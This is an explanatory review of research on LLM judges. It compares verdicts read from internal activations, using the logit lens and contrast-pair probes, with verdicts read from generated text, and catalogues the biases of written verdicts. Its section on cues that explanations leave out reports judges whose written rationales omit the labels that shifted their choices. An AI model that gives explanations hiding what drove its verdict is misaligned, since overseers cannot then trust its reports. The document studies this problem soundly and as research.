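# Reading LLM judgements from internal representations or from generated text, and what this shows about latent knowledge

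## What does it mean to read a judgement from inside a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. An LLM judge is an LLM that is given a text to score or two texts to choose between. People normally take its judgement from the written verdict, which is the score or choice it generates as text. In a body of research, most of it from 2025 and 2026, researchers instead read the judgement from the numbers that the model computes on the way to its reply. Some of them hold that these numbers carry a better judgement than the reply does.

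LLM judges spread because human raters are slow and expensive, and automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely a text resembles a reference text, which is a poor guide when a question has many good answers. In an early systematic study of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and other models grade chatbots' answers. These judges need no reference text, and Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that a new prompt is enough to adapt them to a new task or criterion.

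The best-known use of LLM judges is ranking models. Zheng and colleagues' MT-bench test has 80 two-turn questions; a judge compares different models' answers, and each model's share of wins determines its rank. Judges also filter data. In *DKL* (2026), a work on teaching new knowledge to language models, Llama 3.1 70B (an open-weight model from Meta) rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those that scored 10, which cut one test set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. Judges also supply preference labels for training. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on models that predict human preferences, LLM judges labelled which of two answers was better, following nearly the same guideline as the human annotators. Developers use labels like these to train other models, which can then learn the judge's mistakes.

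The two main formats are pairwise and single-answer judging. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer judging, the judge scores one answer. Zheng and colleagues note that comparing every pair among 10 models takes 45 comparisons per question, and among 100 models it takes 4,950, whereas single-answer judging needs only one score per model. But they add that a score may be too coarse to separate two answers of nearly equal quality, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

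### From prompt to verdict

A pairwise prompt might give an LLM judge a news article and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and require it to choose the more coherent summary. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) used prompts of this kind in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*.

A tokeniser cuts this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Mistral-Small-24B, one of the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied, each vector has 5,120 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 40 of them in this model. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step (often called the MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither step overwrites the vector.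 Each adds its result to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a given token is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention and $m_\ell$ that of the feed-forward step. This running sum is the residual stream. "Hidden activations" is the general name for the vectors that the model computes at each layer and token.

The model predicts its next token from the vector at the last token of the prompt. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, and from the last position it can reach the article, both summaries and the question. After the final layer the model rescales the vector at that position and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

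$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L)),$$

with $L$ the last layer.

Most tokens in the vocabulary are irrelevant to the question. Suppose the token "1" gets a probability of 0.48, the token "2" gets 0.32, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.20. Dropping the other tokens and rescaling gives verdict probabilities of 0.60 for Summary 1 and 0.40 for Summary 2. The software that runs the model chooses a token only after the token probabilities have been computed. It takes either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. If the reply is longer than one token, the software adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the computation again for the next one.

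Verdict probabilities also make it easy to correct for a preference for first or second place. Order-averaging runs the same two summaries in both orders and averages each summary's probability. If the summary that got 0.60 in first place gets only 0.30 in second place, its average is 0.45, and the other summary wins. This doubles the number of runs, and it works fully only if the preference for a position is consistent from one pair to the next, an assumption that Maiya and colleagues state.

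### Where a judgement can be read

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, defines a judge's output as something the model generates: a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. A read-out is broader and includes any procedure that turns a model's text, probabilities or activations into a judgement. The description of the model above includes five places where a researcher can apply a read-out.

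| Read-out | What the researcher takes | Access needed | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text after reasoning | The score or choice at the end of a written explanation | Text only | None |
| Bare verdict | The token that the model generates straight after the prompt | Text only | None |
| Verdict probabilities | The probabilities of "1" and "2" before the software picks one | Output probabilities | None |
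| Logit lens | The same probabilities, computed from a middle layer | Activations and output weights | None |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of hidden activations | Activations | Usually some |

A verdict alone doesn't show how much probability the model gave it. The reply "1" looks the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99. In single-answer judging, the probabilities can also give finer scores than the scale allows. For example, a judge that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 4 has an average score of 3.5, although it can write only one or the other.

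The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a middle layer. The researcher rescales that layer's vector $h_\ell$ and multiplies it by $W$, as the model does after its last layer, then checks which verdict token scores highest. This requires no training. However, $W$ fits the vectors of the last layer, so it may miss information that a middle layer holds in a different form. A variant called the tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer.

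A linear probe drops the model's own output step altogether. It is a small classifier of the form

$$P(\text{Summary 1 is better}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher collects activations for many pairs whose human label is known and adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the formula predicts the labels; the language model itself stays unchanged. Some probes do without labels, and Maiya and colleagues build theirs on contrast pairs, two copies of a prompt that differ only in the answer stated at the end. A logit lens asks which verdict token the model's own output weights would favour at a given layer. An ordinary probe asks whether any weighted sum of the activations predicts what people preferred, and the people's labels choose the weights. The probe thus contains information that the judge never received.

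Every internal read-out is taken at a particular token position as well as a particular layer. Activations at the end of the prompt are computed before the model writes any explanation, while those just before a verdict that follows an explanation also depend on that explanation. Two read-outs of the same model on the same pair can therefore differ because one was taken before the explanation and the other after it.

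Research papers do not always use "generation" to mean free text. The baseline that Maiya and colleagues call generation-based compares the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", so it belongs in the third row of the table. Their main comparison is between two kinds of numbers taken from the model and does not involve written explanations.

### The case against the written verdict

Maiya and colleagues argue that a model's written answer may not reflect its judgement, for several reasons. To get a reply that a program can read, developers often use constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted ones. Suppose a model judging a summary gives a probability of 0.90 to the first word of an explanation, 0.06 to "1" and 0.04 to "2". Constrained decoding discards the 0.90 and outputs "1", a choice based on the remaining 0.10 that may owe as much to how common the digit is as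 to the quality of the summary. The wording of the prompt can also skew the result unintentionally, and verbose reasoning may obscure the core judgement or drift away from it. The researchers' most basic worry is that a model can pick up biases during pretraining, when it learns from vast amounts of text, and then generate falsehoods that someone who sees only its output cannot detect.

They contrast this with the hypothesis that models have latent knowledge, which is information they hold internally but do not reveal in their answers. AI alignment researchers call the problem of getting at this information eliciting latent knowledge. They interpret earlier experiments with probes as suggesting that a classifier can identify this knowledge independently of the biases just listed. They assume that an activation vector is roughly a sum of features, and that one direction among them tracks whether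 a text is consistent with what the model has learned. A probe that finds this direction would read what they call the model's "true 'judgement'" before the output stage could distort it.

The argument is more convincing for constrained decoding and generated explanations than for prompt wording and pretraining. Constrained decoding acts after the last layer, and the model has not yet generated an explanation when it reaches the end of the prompt, so a read-out at that point comes before both. But the prompt passes through every layer, and pretraining shaped the weights of every layer, so their biases can be present in the activations too. The argument then has to assume that bias and judgement lie along different directions, so that a well-chosen weighted sum can ignore the bias and keep the judgement. That may be true in a given model, but reading from the activations does not guarantee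 it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their limitations, where they note that a prompt telling the model to act as a smart professor, for example, can significantly change how well a probe performs.

Text has an advantage over activations because a person can read an explanation and dispute it, whereas a probe returns a number. Zheng and colleagues count such explanations among the main benefits of LLM judges.

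### Accuracy and faithfulness

Studies in this literature nearly always judge one read-out better than another by its agreement with human labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram explicitly define accuracy as agreement with a human-labelled preference, which they treat as a noisy target. Maiya and colleagues use the majority vote of a panel for chatbot answers, and human ratings of qualities such as coherence, empathy and surprise for summaries and stories. But some of the benchmarks in Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, take their labels from GPT-4, so accuracy on those benchmarks means agreement with another model.

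Human labels are noisy because people disagree. On MT-bench, where most of the raters were graduate students, Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81% of the votes in which neither declared a tie, and on 63% when ties were counted. A read-out can agree with human labels more often than people agree with each other. If raters shared an underlying preference and each reported it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, two raters would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, but a read-out that always found the shared preference would agree with either rater in 90%. Accuracy above the rate of human agreement is therefore not a sign of superhuman judgement.

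A read-out is faithful if it reports the judgement that the model's own computation reached, whether or not people would agree with it. Suppose a judge's computation consistently favours the longer answer, on a benchmark where people prefer the shorter one. A faithful read-out would report "longer" and score badly. A probe trained on the human labels could detect the length of the answers in the activations, learn to report "shorter", and score well while misreporting the judge. Higher accuracy alone therefore cannot show that a probe has recovered the model's own judgement. Agreement with people can be checked against human labels, but there are no such labels for faithfulness, so the evidence has to come from how the model works.

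### Decodable, causally influential, used

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to confuse. One is that information is decodable, meaning that someone can predict it from the activations. For example, annotators' preference between two summaries is decodable at layer 20 if a probe on that layer can predict it for pairs the probe has not seen before. This does not show that anything later in the model depends on that information, because activations carry a great deal of information about a text, and much of it may not affect the reply.

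Activations are causally influential if changing them changes the verdict. To test this, a researcher can run the prompt with the two summaries swapped and copy the activations of a middle layer from that run into the original run. If the reply changes from "1" to "2", something in those activations affects the verdict. It is unclear what, because the copied activations contain information about the summaries' order and lengths as well as any assessment of their coherence.

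The judge used the information if it relied on it to reach this verdict in an ordinary run. For example, a judge might answer "1" because its activations marked Summary 1 as more coherent along the direction the probe reads. Use is a stronger claim than decodability and causal influence combined. The annotators' preference might be decodable from one direction in a layer while the verdict depends on another direction in the same layer. An edit may also push the activations into a state that no real prompt would produce. The model's response then shows what can change the verdict, but not necessarily what normally does. Mukherjee and Sitaram claim decodability and causal influence for the judges they studied, but leave use open and avoid saying that a judge "knows" the better answer.

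## What distorts the verdicts that models write?

An internal read-out can only avoid errors that enter after the layer and token where the researcher reads. Some errors in written verdicts enter late, when the software draws a token at random, rounds a judgement to a whole score or applies constrained decoding. Others are learned, such as a preference for the first answer or the longer one. Most researchers who test LLM judges work only with prompts and replies, so they cannot see where in the model an error arises, but they can often narrow it down by changing one thing at a time.

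### Repeated runs and different scales

Lee, Hong and Thorne tested whether an LLM judge gives the same text the same score each time (*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, 2024). They drew five scores per text at temperature 1.0, which samples each token from the model's unmodified probabilities. The scales were 1 to 5, 1 to 10, five verbal grades from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes or no. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

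In a small test on harmlessness ratings, Llama-2 7B's agreement between runs, measured by alpha, was 0.68 on the 1-to-5 scale and 0.37 on the verbal grades. At a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favours the most probable token, these rose to 0.95 and 0.85. But the model's numerical scores and verbal grades hardly agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.05 at the higher temperature and 0.25 at the lower. Random sampling therefore explains most of this model's disagreement between runs but little of its disagreement between scales. GPT-4 was much more consistent between the two scales, with an alpha of 0.91.

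Verdicts are not fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four Gemini and Claude judges ten times on identical comparisons and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. He suspects that tiny rounding differences are the cause, and that these can vary with the other requests a server is processing, but he did not test this. If he is right, the noise affects the activations as well. The noise matters mainly for close comparisons, and for his main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it never changed whether a model won or lost overall against the baseline.

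### Scores that contradict choices

A judge's scores can also conflict with its choices between pairs of answers. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had judges score answers individually from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. They counted a conflict whenever the scores and the choice did not match, including when two answers got equal scores but the judge preferred one of them. Conflicts occurred on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama-3.2-3B.

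Whole-number scores cause some of these conflicts. Suppose a judge gives one answer a probability of 0.6 for a score of 4 and 0.4 for a score of 5, and gives another answer 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 3. It writes "4" for both. The expected score,

$$S = \sum_s s \cdot p(s),$$

is 4.4 for the first answer and 3.6 for the second. Wang and colleagues computed expected scores on a 100-point scale, which cut conflicts to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 23% for GPT-4o. Some of the remaining conflicts may be an artefact of the definition, because a tie in the pairwise comparison conflicts with any difference in scores, however small. The others must come from differences between the probabilities that the two prompts produce, and no better way of rounding can remove those.

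They also checked whether a judge's pairwise choices formed a consistent order. A judge violates this if it prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C. For Llama-3.1-70B, 15% of groups of five answers contained such a violation. Averaging the verdict probabilities over both answer orders reduced this to 4%, but agreement with the human-checked labels rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

### Restricted output formats

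Developers who need a reply in a fixed format such as JSON can ask for it in the prompt, enforce it with constrained decoding, or do both. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that such restrictions can make models worse at reasoning but better at classification. Researchers have since disagreed about the cause.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models and attributes most of the accuracy lost under required output formats to the instruction in the prompt, and only a fraction to constrained decoding. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three open-weight models on 200 school maths problems. Asking for JSON barely reduced accuracy, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), a reply to the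 original criticism, constrained decoding did better than unconstrained decoding once the prompts and output formats matched. The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that JSON lowered maths scores by 36 points for Claude Haiku and 12 for GPT-4o, and that letting Haiku reason first and format afterwards recovered 80% of its loss.

A researcher who reads the activations doesn't need JSON, so they can leave out both the instruction to produce it and the constrained decoding. But most of this evidence comes from maths and other tasks in which the model has to work out an answer. Giving a bare verdict is closer to classification, where restrictions helped in the 2024 work.

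*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares two ways of reading a judge's verdict. The prompt asked for exactly one character, but on a benchmark of mostly technical questions, three Qwen3 judges would have begun with some other token on 12% to 49% of answer pairs. For these pairs, the first method took whichever verdict token was more probable at the first position, as constrained decoding does. The second let the model continue writing and took the choice from its text. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed which one was chosen in 89.7% of cases with the first method and 47.5% with the second. In 827 of the 829 changes under the first method, the judge had picked whichever answer came first both times.

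A forced choice can make a judge look far more biased towards the option shown first than its generated text suggests. It did much less harm to accuracy, which changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, because the judges were near chance on these pairs with either method. Maiya and colleagues' baseline also compares the probabilities of two verdict tokens, so it may show the same inflated position bias, although averaging over both orders could cancel much of it.

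### Position, length, style and self-preference

Position bias varies greatly between judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. On MT-bench the gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a gap above 10 points even though they almost always repeated their verdicts when given the same prompt again, so repeatable verdicts are not evidence that a judge is unbiased.

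The bias also seems to depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a benchmark of summaries, it strongly preferred whichever summary came second. Of the 908 comparisons counted as biased, there were 794 where it chose the second summary in both orders and one where it chose the first in both orders.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, far weaker than reports from 2023 had suggested. But a correlation across ordinary answers mixes the effect of length with that of quality. If longer answers tend to be better and a judge penalises length, the two effects can cancel out.

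Controlled edits avoid this problem. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) changed one feature of a comparison at a time, for example by padding an answer, adding a fake citation or rewriting it in an angry or cheerful tone. They tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and generate no text. Each decision model was biased in three to eight of twelve tests. Tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The LLM judges from 2026 were less biased and hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

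This result is some evidence against the view that generating text is what distorts a judgement. Most decision models are LLMs that developers have fine-tuned to return probabilities. One of them, Perplexity Decider, is Qwen3.8-27B with a decision component in place of its text output. The decision models wrote no text but were still biased, more so than the judges that wrote a short explanation before their verdict. However, decision models are an imperfect comparison for probes, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and probing does not.

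Earlier research, which Lukassen and colleagues review, also found that judges favour their own outputs. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) did not find this when it compared how judges rated health advice from their own model family with how people and other judges rated it. The difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Only two families served as both writers and judges, so the result may not hold for others.

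### Cues that explanations leave out

A bias would do less harm if the judge's explanation revealed it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a made-up label for each text, such as a date of 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. They then swapped the labels, changed nothing else, and measured how much more often the judge picked a text when it had the first label than when it had the second.

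| Judge | Texts | Labels | Net shift towards the first label | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 / 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 2025 / 1950 | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 2025 / 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated / uneducated author | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | Human / LLM author | 45 points | 1.5% |
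| All six judges | Both | Male / female author | −6 to +4 points | 0% |

These are net shifts, so flips in opposite directions cancel and the share of verdicts that changed may be higher. Models that mentioned a label did not always rely on it. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual answers, yet swapping that label shifted its choices by only 3 points.

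A recent date can be a fair reason to trust a factual answer, so some of these shifts may not be errors. It is a weaker reason to prefer a story, and several of the largest shifts occurred with stories. The prompt also asked for only a brief reason and listed the choice before the reason, so a judge that followed this order wrote its explanation after its verdict. Such an explanation cannot have produced the verdict and is poor evidence of what did. The results therefore support Maiya and colleagues' worry that someone who reads only the output can miss a bias, but they do not show that the activations contain an unbiased judgement.

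### Judges that agree with one another

Several judges can agree and still be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues studied this with 42 judges on two benchmarks in Indian languages. Their main comparison uses five of these judges on 1,182 items from one benchmark, because only that one had three separate human ratings for each item. They computed the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

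| What was rated | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

The researchers class the first two criteria as subjective. On these, the model judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Most of that gap disappeared for task quality, which had requirements that a rater could check.

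If the judges' errors were independent, averaging many judges would cancel them. To test this, the researchers treated each set of scores as a vector and converted its correlation with the human scores into an angle, $\theta = \arccos|r|$, so that a smaller angle means closer agreement. For linguistic acceptability, one judge was on average 75.4° from the mean of two human raters, the average of five judges was 67.6° away, and a third human rater was 64.4° away. The researchers extrapolate that the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would still be 66.5° away. The judges therefore seem to share errors, or criteria that people do not share, which averaging would not remove.

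### What an earlier read-out could avoid

The distortions above enter at different points, which determines whether an internal read-out could help even in principle.

| Distortion | Where it enters | Could an internal read-out avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of a token | After the last layer | Yes, but verdict probabilities also avoid it |
| Rounding to a whole score | After the last layer | Yes, but an expected score also avoids it |
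| Forced choice of a verdict token | After the last layer | Yes, if the model has already reached a judgement |
| Drift in a written explanation | During generation | Yes, at the end of the prompt, but without any benefit from reasoning |
| Wording of the prompt | Before the first layer | No, unless the researcher changes the prompt |
| Position, length, tone and labels | Inside the layers | Only if quality can be separated from the bias |
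| A criterion the model does not represent | Absent from the activations | No |

Errors that arise late in a model's computation are the strongest case for reading judgements from its internal representations. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) supports this case. It reports that open-weight models have a shared judgement signal that passes through fragile final stages specific to each output format. But the probabilities a model assigns to possible verdicts already avoid the random sampling and rounding that can distort a written score, so a probe has to outperform those probabilities, not just the written score, to show that activations add information.

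Whether a linear probe can recover a judgement without a learned bias depends on what the layer's activations still contain. Suppose a judge picks Summary 1 when $q + \beta c$ is positive, where $q$ is how much better Summary 1 is, $c$ is how much longer it is, and $\beta$ is the strength of the length bias. With $q = -1$, $c = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the total is 0.5, so the judge wrongly picks Summary 1. If the activations contain both this total and $c$ separately, a linear probe can subtract $0.5c$ and recover $q = -1$. If they contain only the total, a linear probe cannot recover $q$.

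Some evidence suggests that activations carry information about bias. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that linear probes given activations from only one order of a pair of answers could predict whether the verdict would flip in the other order. This shows that a judge's sensitivity to position can be decoded, but not that an unbiased judgement can be. A probe also needs suitable training labels, because if the annotators preferred longer answers, the probe would learn to keep the length bias.

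Some learned biases have simpler remedies than a probe. Averaging verdicts over different answer orders reduces position bias, and a developer can delete a sentence about the author's age or education before passing the text to the judge. Length and tone cannot be removed without rewriting the answer, so a probe that separated them from quality would be more useful for those biases.

The gap between judges and people on subjective criteria is harder to explain. Mukherjee and colleagues analysed only scores, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the judges fail to detect what people care about or detect it but give it too little weight. In the first case, there would be nothing for a probe to read. In the second, a probe trained on human labels could agree with people more often than the judge does, but it would not faithfully reflect the judge's own assessment.

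## Can a linear probe tell which of two answers a model judges better?

Maiya and colleagues compared probes with verdict probabilities on 15 open-weight models. The probes matched human labels more often than the verdict probabilities did in all but one test case. For one type of probe, the direction was found without human labels.

### How contrast pairs isolate a judgement

Burns, Ye and colleagues developed the method for yes-no questions in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a model two copies of a question such as "Are cats mammals?", one ending with "Yes" and the other with "No", and compared the activations. Without using labels, the version that Maiya and colleagues adopted averaged 70.1% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained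 on labels averaged 83.7%.

To apply this to judging, Maiya and colleagues give the model two texts and ask which is better on some criterion. They then add a sentence that states a choice, such as "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice 1". A second copy of the prompt ends in "2" instead. They run both copies through the model without having it generate any text, and compare the activation vectors at the final token, taken after the last layer and before the final rescaling.

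Let $\phi(x_i^+)$ be the vector for pair $i$ when the prompt ends in "Choice 1", and $\phi(x_i^-)$ the vector when it ends in "Choice 2". Maiya and colleagues assume that each vector is roughly a sum of features. The two copies contain the same texts, so they share most of these features, and subtracting one vector from the other removes them:

$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) \approx \Delta_{\text{syntax}} + \Delta_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

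$\Delta_{\text{syntax}}$ is the difference between the tokens "1" and "2" themselves, which should be about the same for every pair. $\Delta_{\text{knowledge}}$ is the difference between a statement that fits what the model has learned and one that does not. Its direction should reverse depending on whether Choice 1 or Choice 2 is better.

To remove the constant difference between the tokens, the researchers centre each side by subtracting its mean over the dataset:

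$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-,$$

$$d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-).$$

If human labels are available, logistic regression finds the weights $w$ that best predict them:

$$P(\text{Choice 1 is better}) = \sigma(w \cdot d_i).$$

Without labels, the researchers take the first principal component of the differences $d_i$, the direction along which they vary most, and classify each pair by the sign of its projection onto that direction. This works only if the judgement is the largest remaining source of variation. If the differences varied more with another property, such as whether the stated choice was the longer text, this component would follow that property instead.

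### A worked example

Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. Suppose a model produces these activations for four pairs of summaries:

| Pair | Prompt ends in "Choice 1" | Prompt ends in "Choice 2" | Difference before centring | Difference after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| B | (5, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
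| C | (2, −1) | (0, 1) | (2, −2) | (0, −2) |
| D | (4, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, −2) | (0, −2) |

The means are (3.5, 0) for "Choice 1" and (1.5, 0) for "Choice 2". Centring pair A therefore gives (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), and subtracting the second from the first leaves (0, 2).

The first number varies from pair to pair because the summaries differ, and subtraction removes that variation. Subtraction leaves a constant 2, which comes from the tokens "1" and "2", and centring removes it. Only the second number then distinguishes the pairs.

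If people preferred Choice 1 in pairs A and B and Choice 2 in pairs C and D, logistic regression would give the second number a positive weight. With a weight of 1, the predicted probability that Choice 1 is better would be $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ for A and B and $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ for C and D.

The first principal component finds the same axis without labels, but it does not determine which end means "better". The directions (0, 1) and (0, −1) describe the same axis, but Choice 1 wins in A and B under one and in C and D under the other.

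Burns and colleagues had the same problem. When they evaluated their main method, they tried both signs on the test set and kept the more accurate one, so the method's score could not fall below 50%. They also described how the sign could, in principle, be settled without labels. Maiya and colleagues don't explain how they settled it, and mention the sign only when they compare the directions of different probes. The sign must have been settled somehow, because a probe that is right 80% of the time is right only 20% of the time with the wrong sign.

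If human labels decided the sign, the probe was not strictly unsupervised, but very few labels were needed. For a probe with 80% accuracy, a majority vote over 11 labelled pairs would pick the correct sign about 99% of the time. A researcher could also choose the sign that makes the probe agree more often with the model's own verdicts, though this would fail on any task where most of those verdicts are wrong.

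Centring also removes position bias if the model leans towards the first answer by the same amount in every pair, because that lean is part of the mean difference. Order-averaging does the same for verdict probabilities. But centring can also remove part of the judgement when one position holds the better answer more often. Suppose pairs A, B and C all had a difference of (2, 2) and only D had (2, −2). After centring, the second numbers would be 1, 1, 1 and −3. These still have the right signs, but a new pair with a weak preference of 0.5 for Choice 1 would move to −0.5, which wrongly favours Choice 2. A probe without labels therefore works best when the better answer comes first about half the time, which a researcher can arrange by shuffling the order.

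### Results without labels

Maiya and colleagues first tested the probes on MT-bench, using Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. On a balanced choice between two options, random guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Probes trained with and without labels both scored about 0.8, higher than the verdict probabilities did.

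They then used six other datasets and added the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, so the models ranged from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three of the datasets contain human ratings of the quality of news summaries (NEWSROOM and SummEval) and short stories (HANNA). The researchers converted these ratings into pairwise preferences. The other three datasets test common sense. The judge picks the more consistent ending to a story in ROCStories, the more sensible answer to a question about a passage in MCTACO, and the earlier of two events in CaTeRS.

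The main baseline was the model's verdict probabilities, averaged over both orders of the pair. For text quality, the researchers also had the models score each text from 1 to 5, and tested G-Eval, a method that uses expected scores. Probes trained without labels beat these baselines for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose probe fell short in one test case. Within a model family, a small model's probe almost always did better than a much larger model's prompted judgement. The probes and the order-averaged baseline need about the same compute, since each runs the model twice per pair.

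The baseline may have had a disadvantage unrelated to where the researchers read the judgement. They describe adding the sentence ending in "Choice" only when they collect activations for the probes. That sentence makes "1" or "2" the natural next token. The baseline prompt just asks for a single choice, so a chat model might begin its reply with another word. Villuri and colleagues found severe position bias in that situation. A closer comparison would add the same sentence to both prompts and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" just before the final token. Any remaining advantage for the probe would then be easier to attribute to the activations.

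Maiya and colleagues also trained probes at every layer of the Llama and Gemma models on MT-bench. Probes trained with labels improved gradually and levelled off about 40% to 50% of the way through the model. Probes trained without labels stayed near an F1 of 0.5 in the early layers, then jumped to about 0.8. The jump came earlier in larger models of the same family. The researchers think a judgement can be decodable before it becomes the most prominent difference between the two copies. A probe trained with labels can detect the judgement once it is decodable, whereas the first principal component captures it only once it is also the most prominent difference.

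### Adding labels and comparing with fine-tuning

For each of the six datasets, Maiya and colleagues also trained probes on 5,000 labelled pairs. These usually did better than the probes trained without labels, and the improvement was larger for text quality than for common sense. The researchers think this is because text quality is more subjective, so labels help the probe match the particular raters' preferences.

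If they are right, a supervised probe may score better because it reflects the raters' priorities rather than the model's own judgement. The probe trained without labels is better evidence about the model because the raters did not influence its direction, except perhaps its sign.

The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the same number of examples. They tried both full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added weights. The supervised probes did better than the fine-tuned models at every size on both groups of tasks. The gap was much smaller on common sense than on text quality, where even the probes trained without labels beat the fine-tuned models by a wide margin.

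This comparison gave both methods equal access to labels, but the fine-tuned models made only one pass through the 5,000 examples, and longer training might have helped them. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes once enough labels are available. Mukherjee and Sitaram later also compared probes with fine-tuned judges using equal numbers of human labels.

The way the researchers split the data may also have affected the results. They describe fitting and testing probes on random halves of each dataset, but do not say whether pairs that shared an article or a summary stayed in the same half. If such pairs were separated, a supervised probe might learn which summaries people liked and score those same summaries higher in test pairs. Fine-tuned models could have done the same, so this could inflate both results without explaining the gap between them.

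### Transfer between datasets

Testing a probe on a different dataset rules out this kind of overlap. Maiya and colleagues trained a probe on each of the six datasets with Llama 3.1 70B and tested it on the other five. For each test dataset, the table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores among the five probes trained on the other datasets.

| Test dataset | Probes with labels | Probes without labels |
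|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.63–0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | 0.58–0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | 0.59–0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
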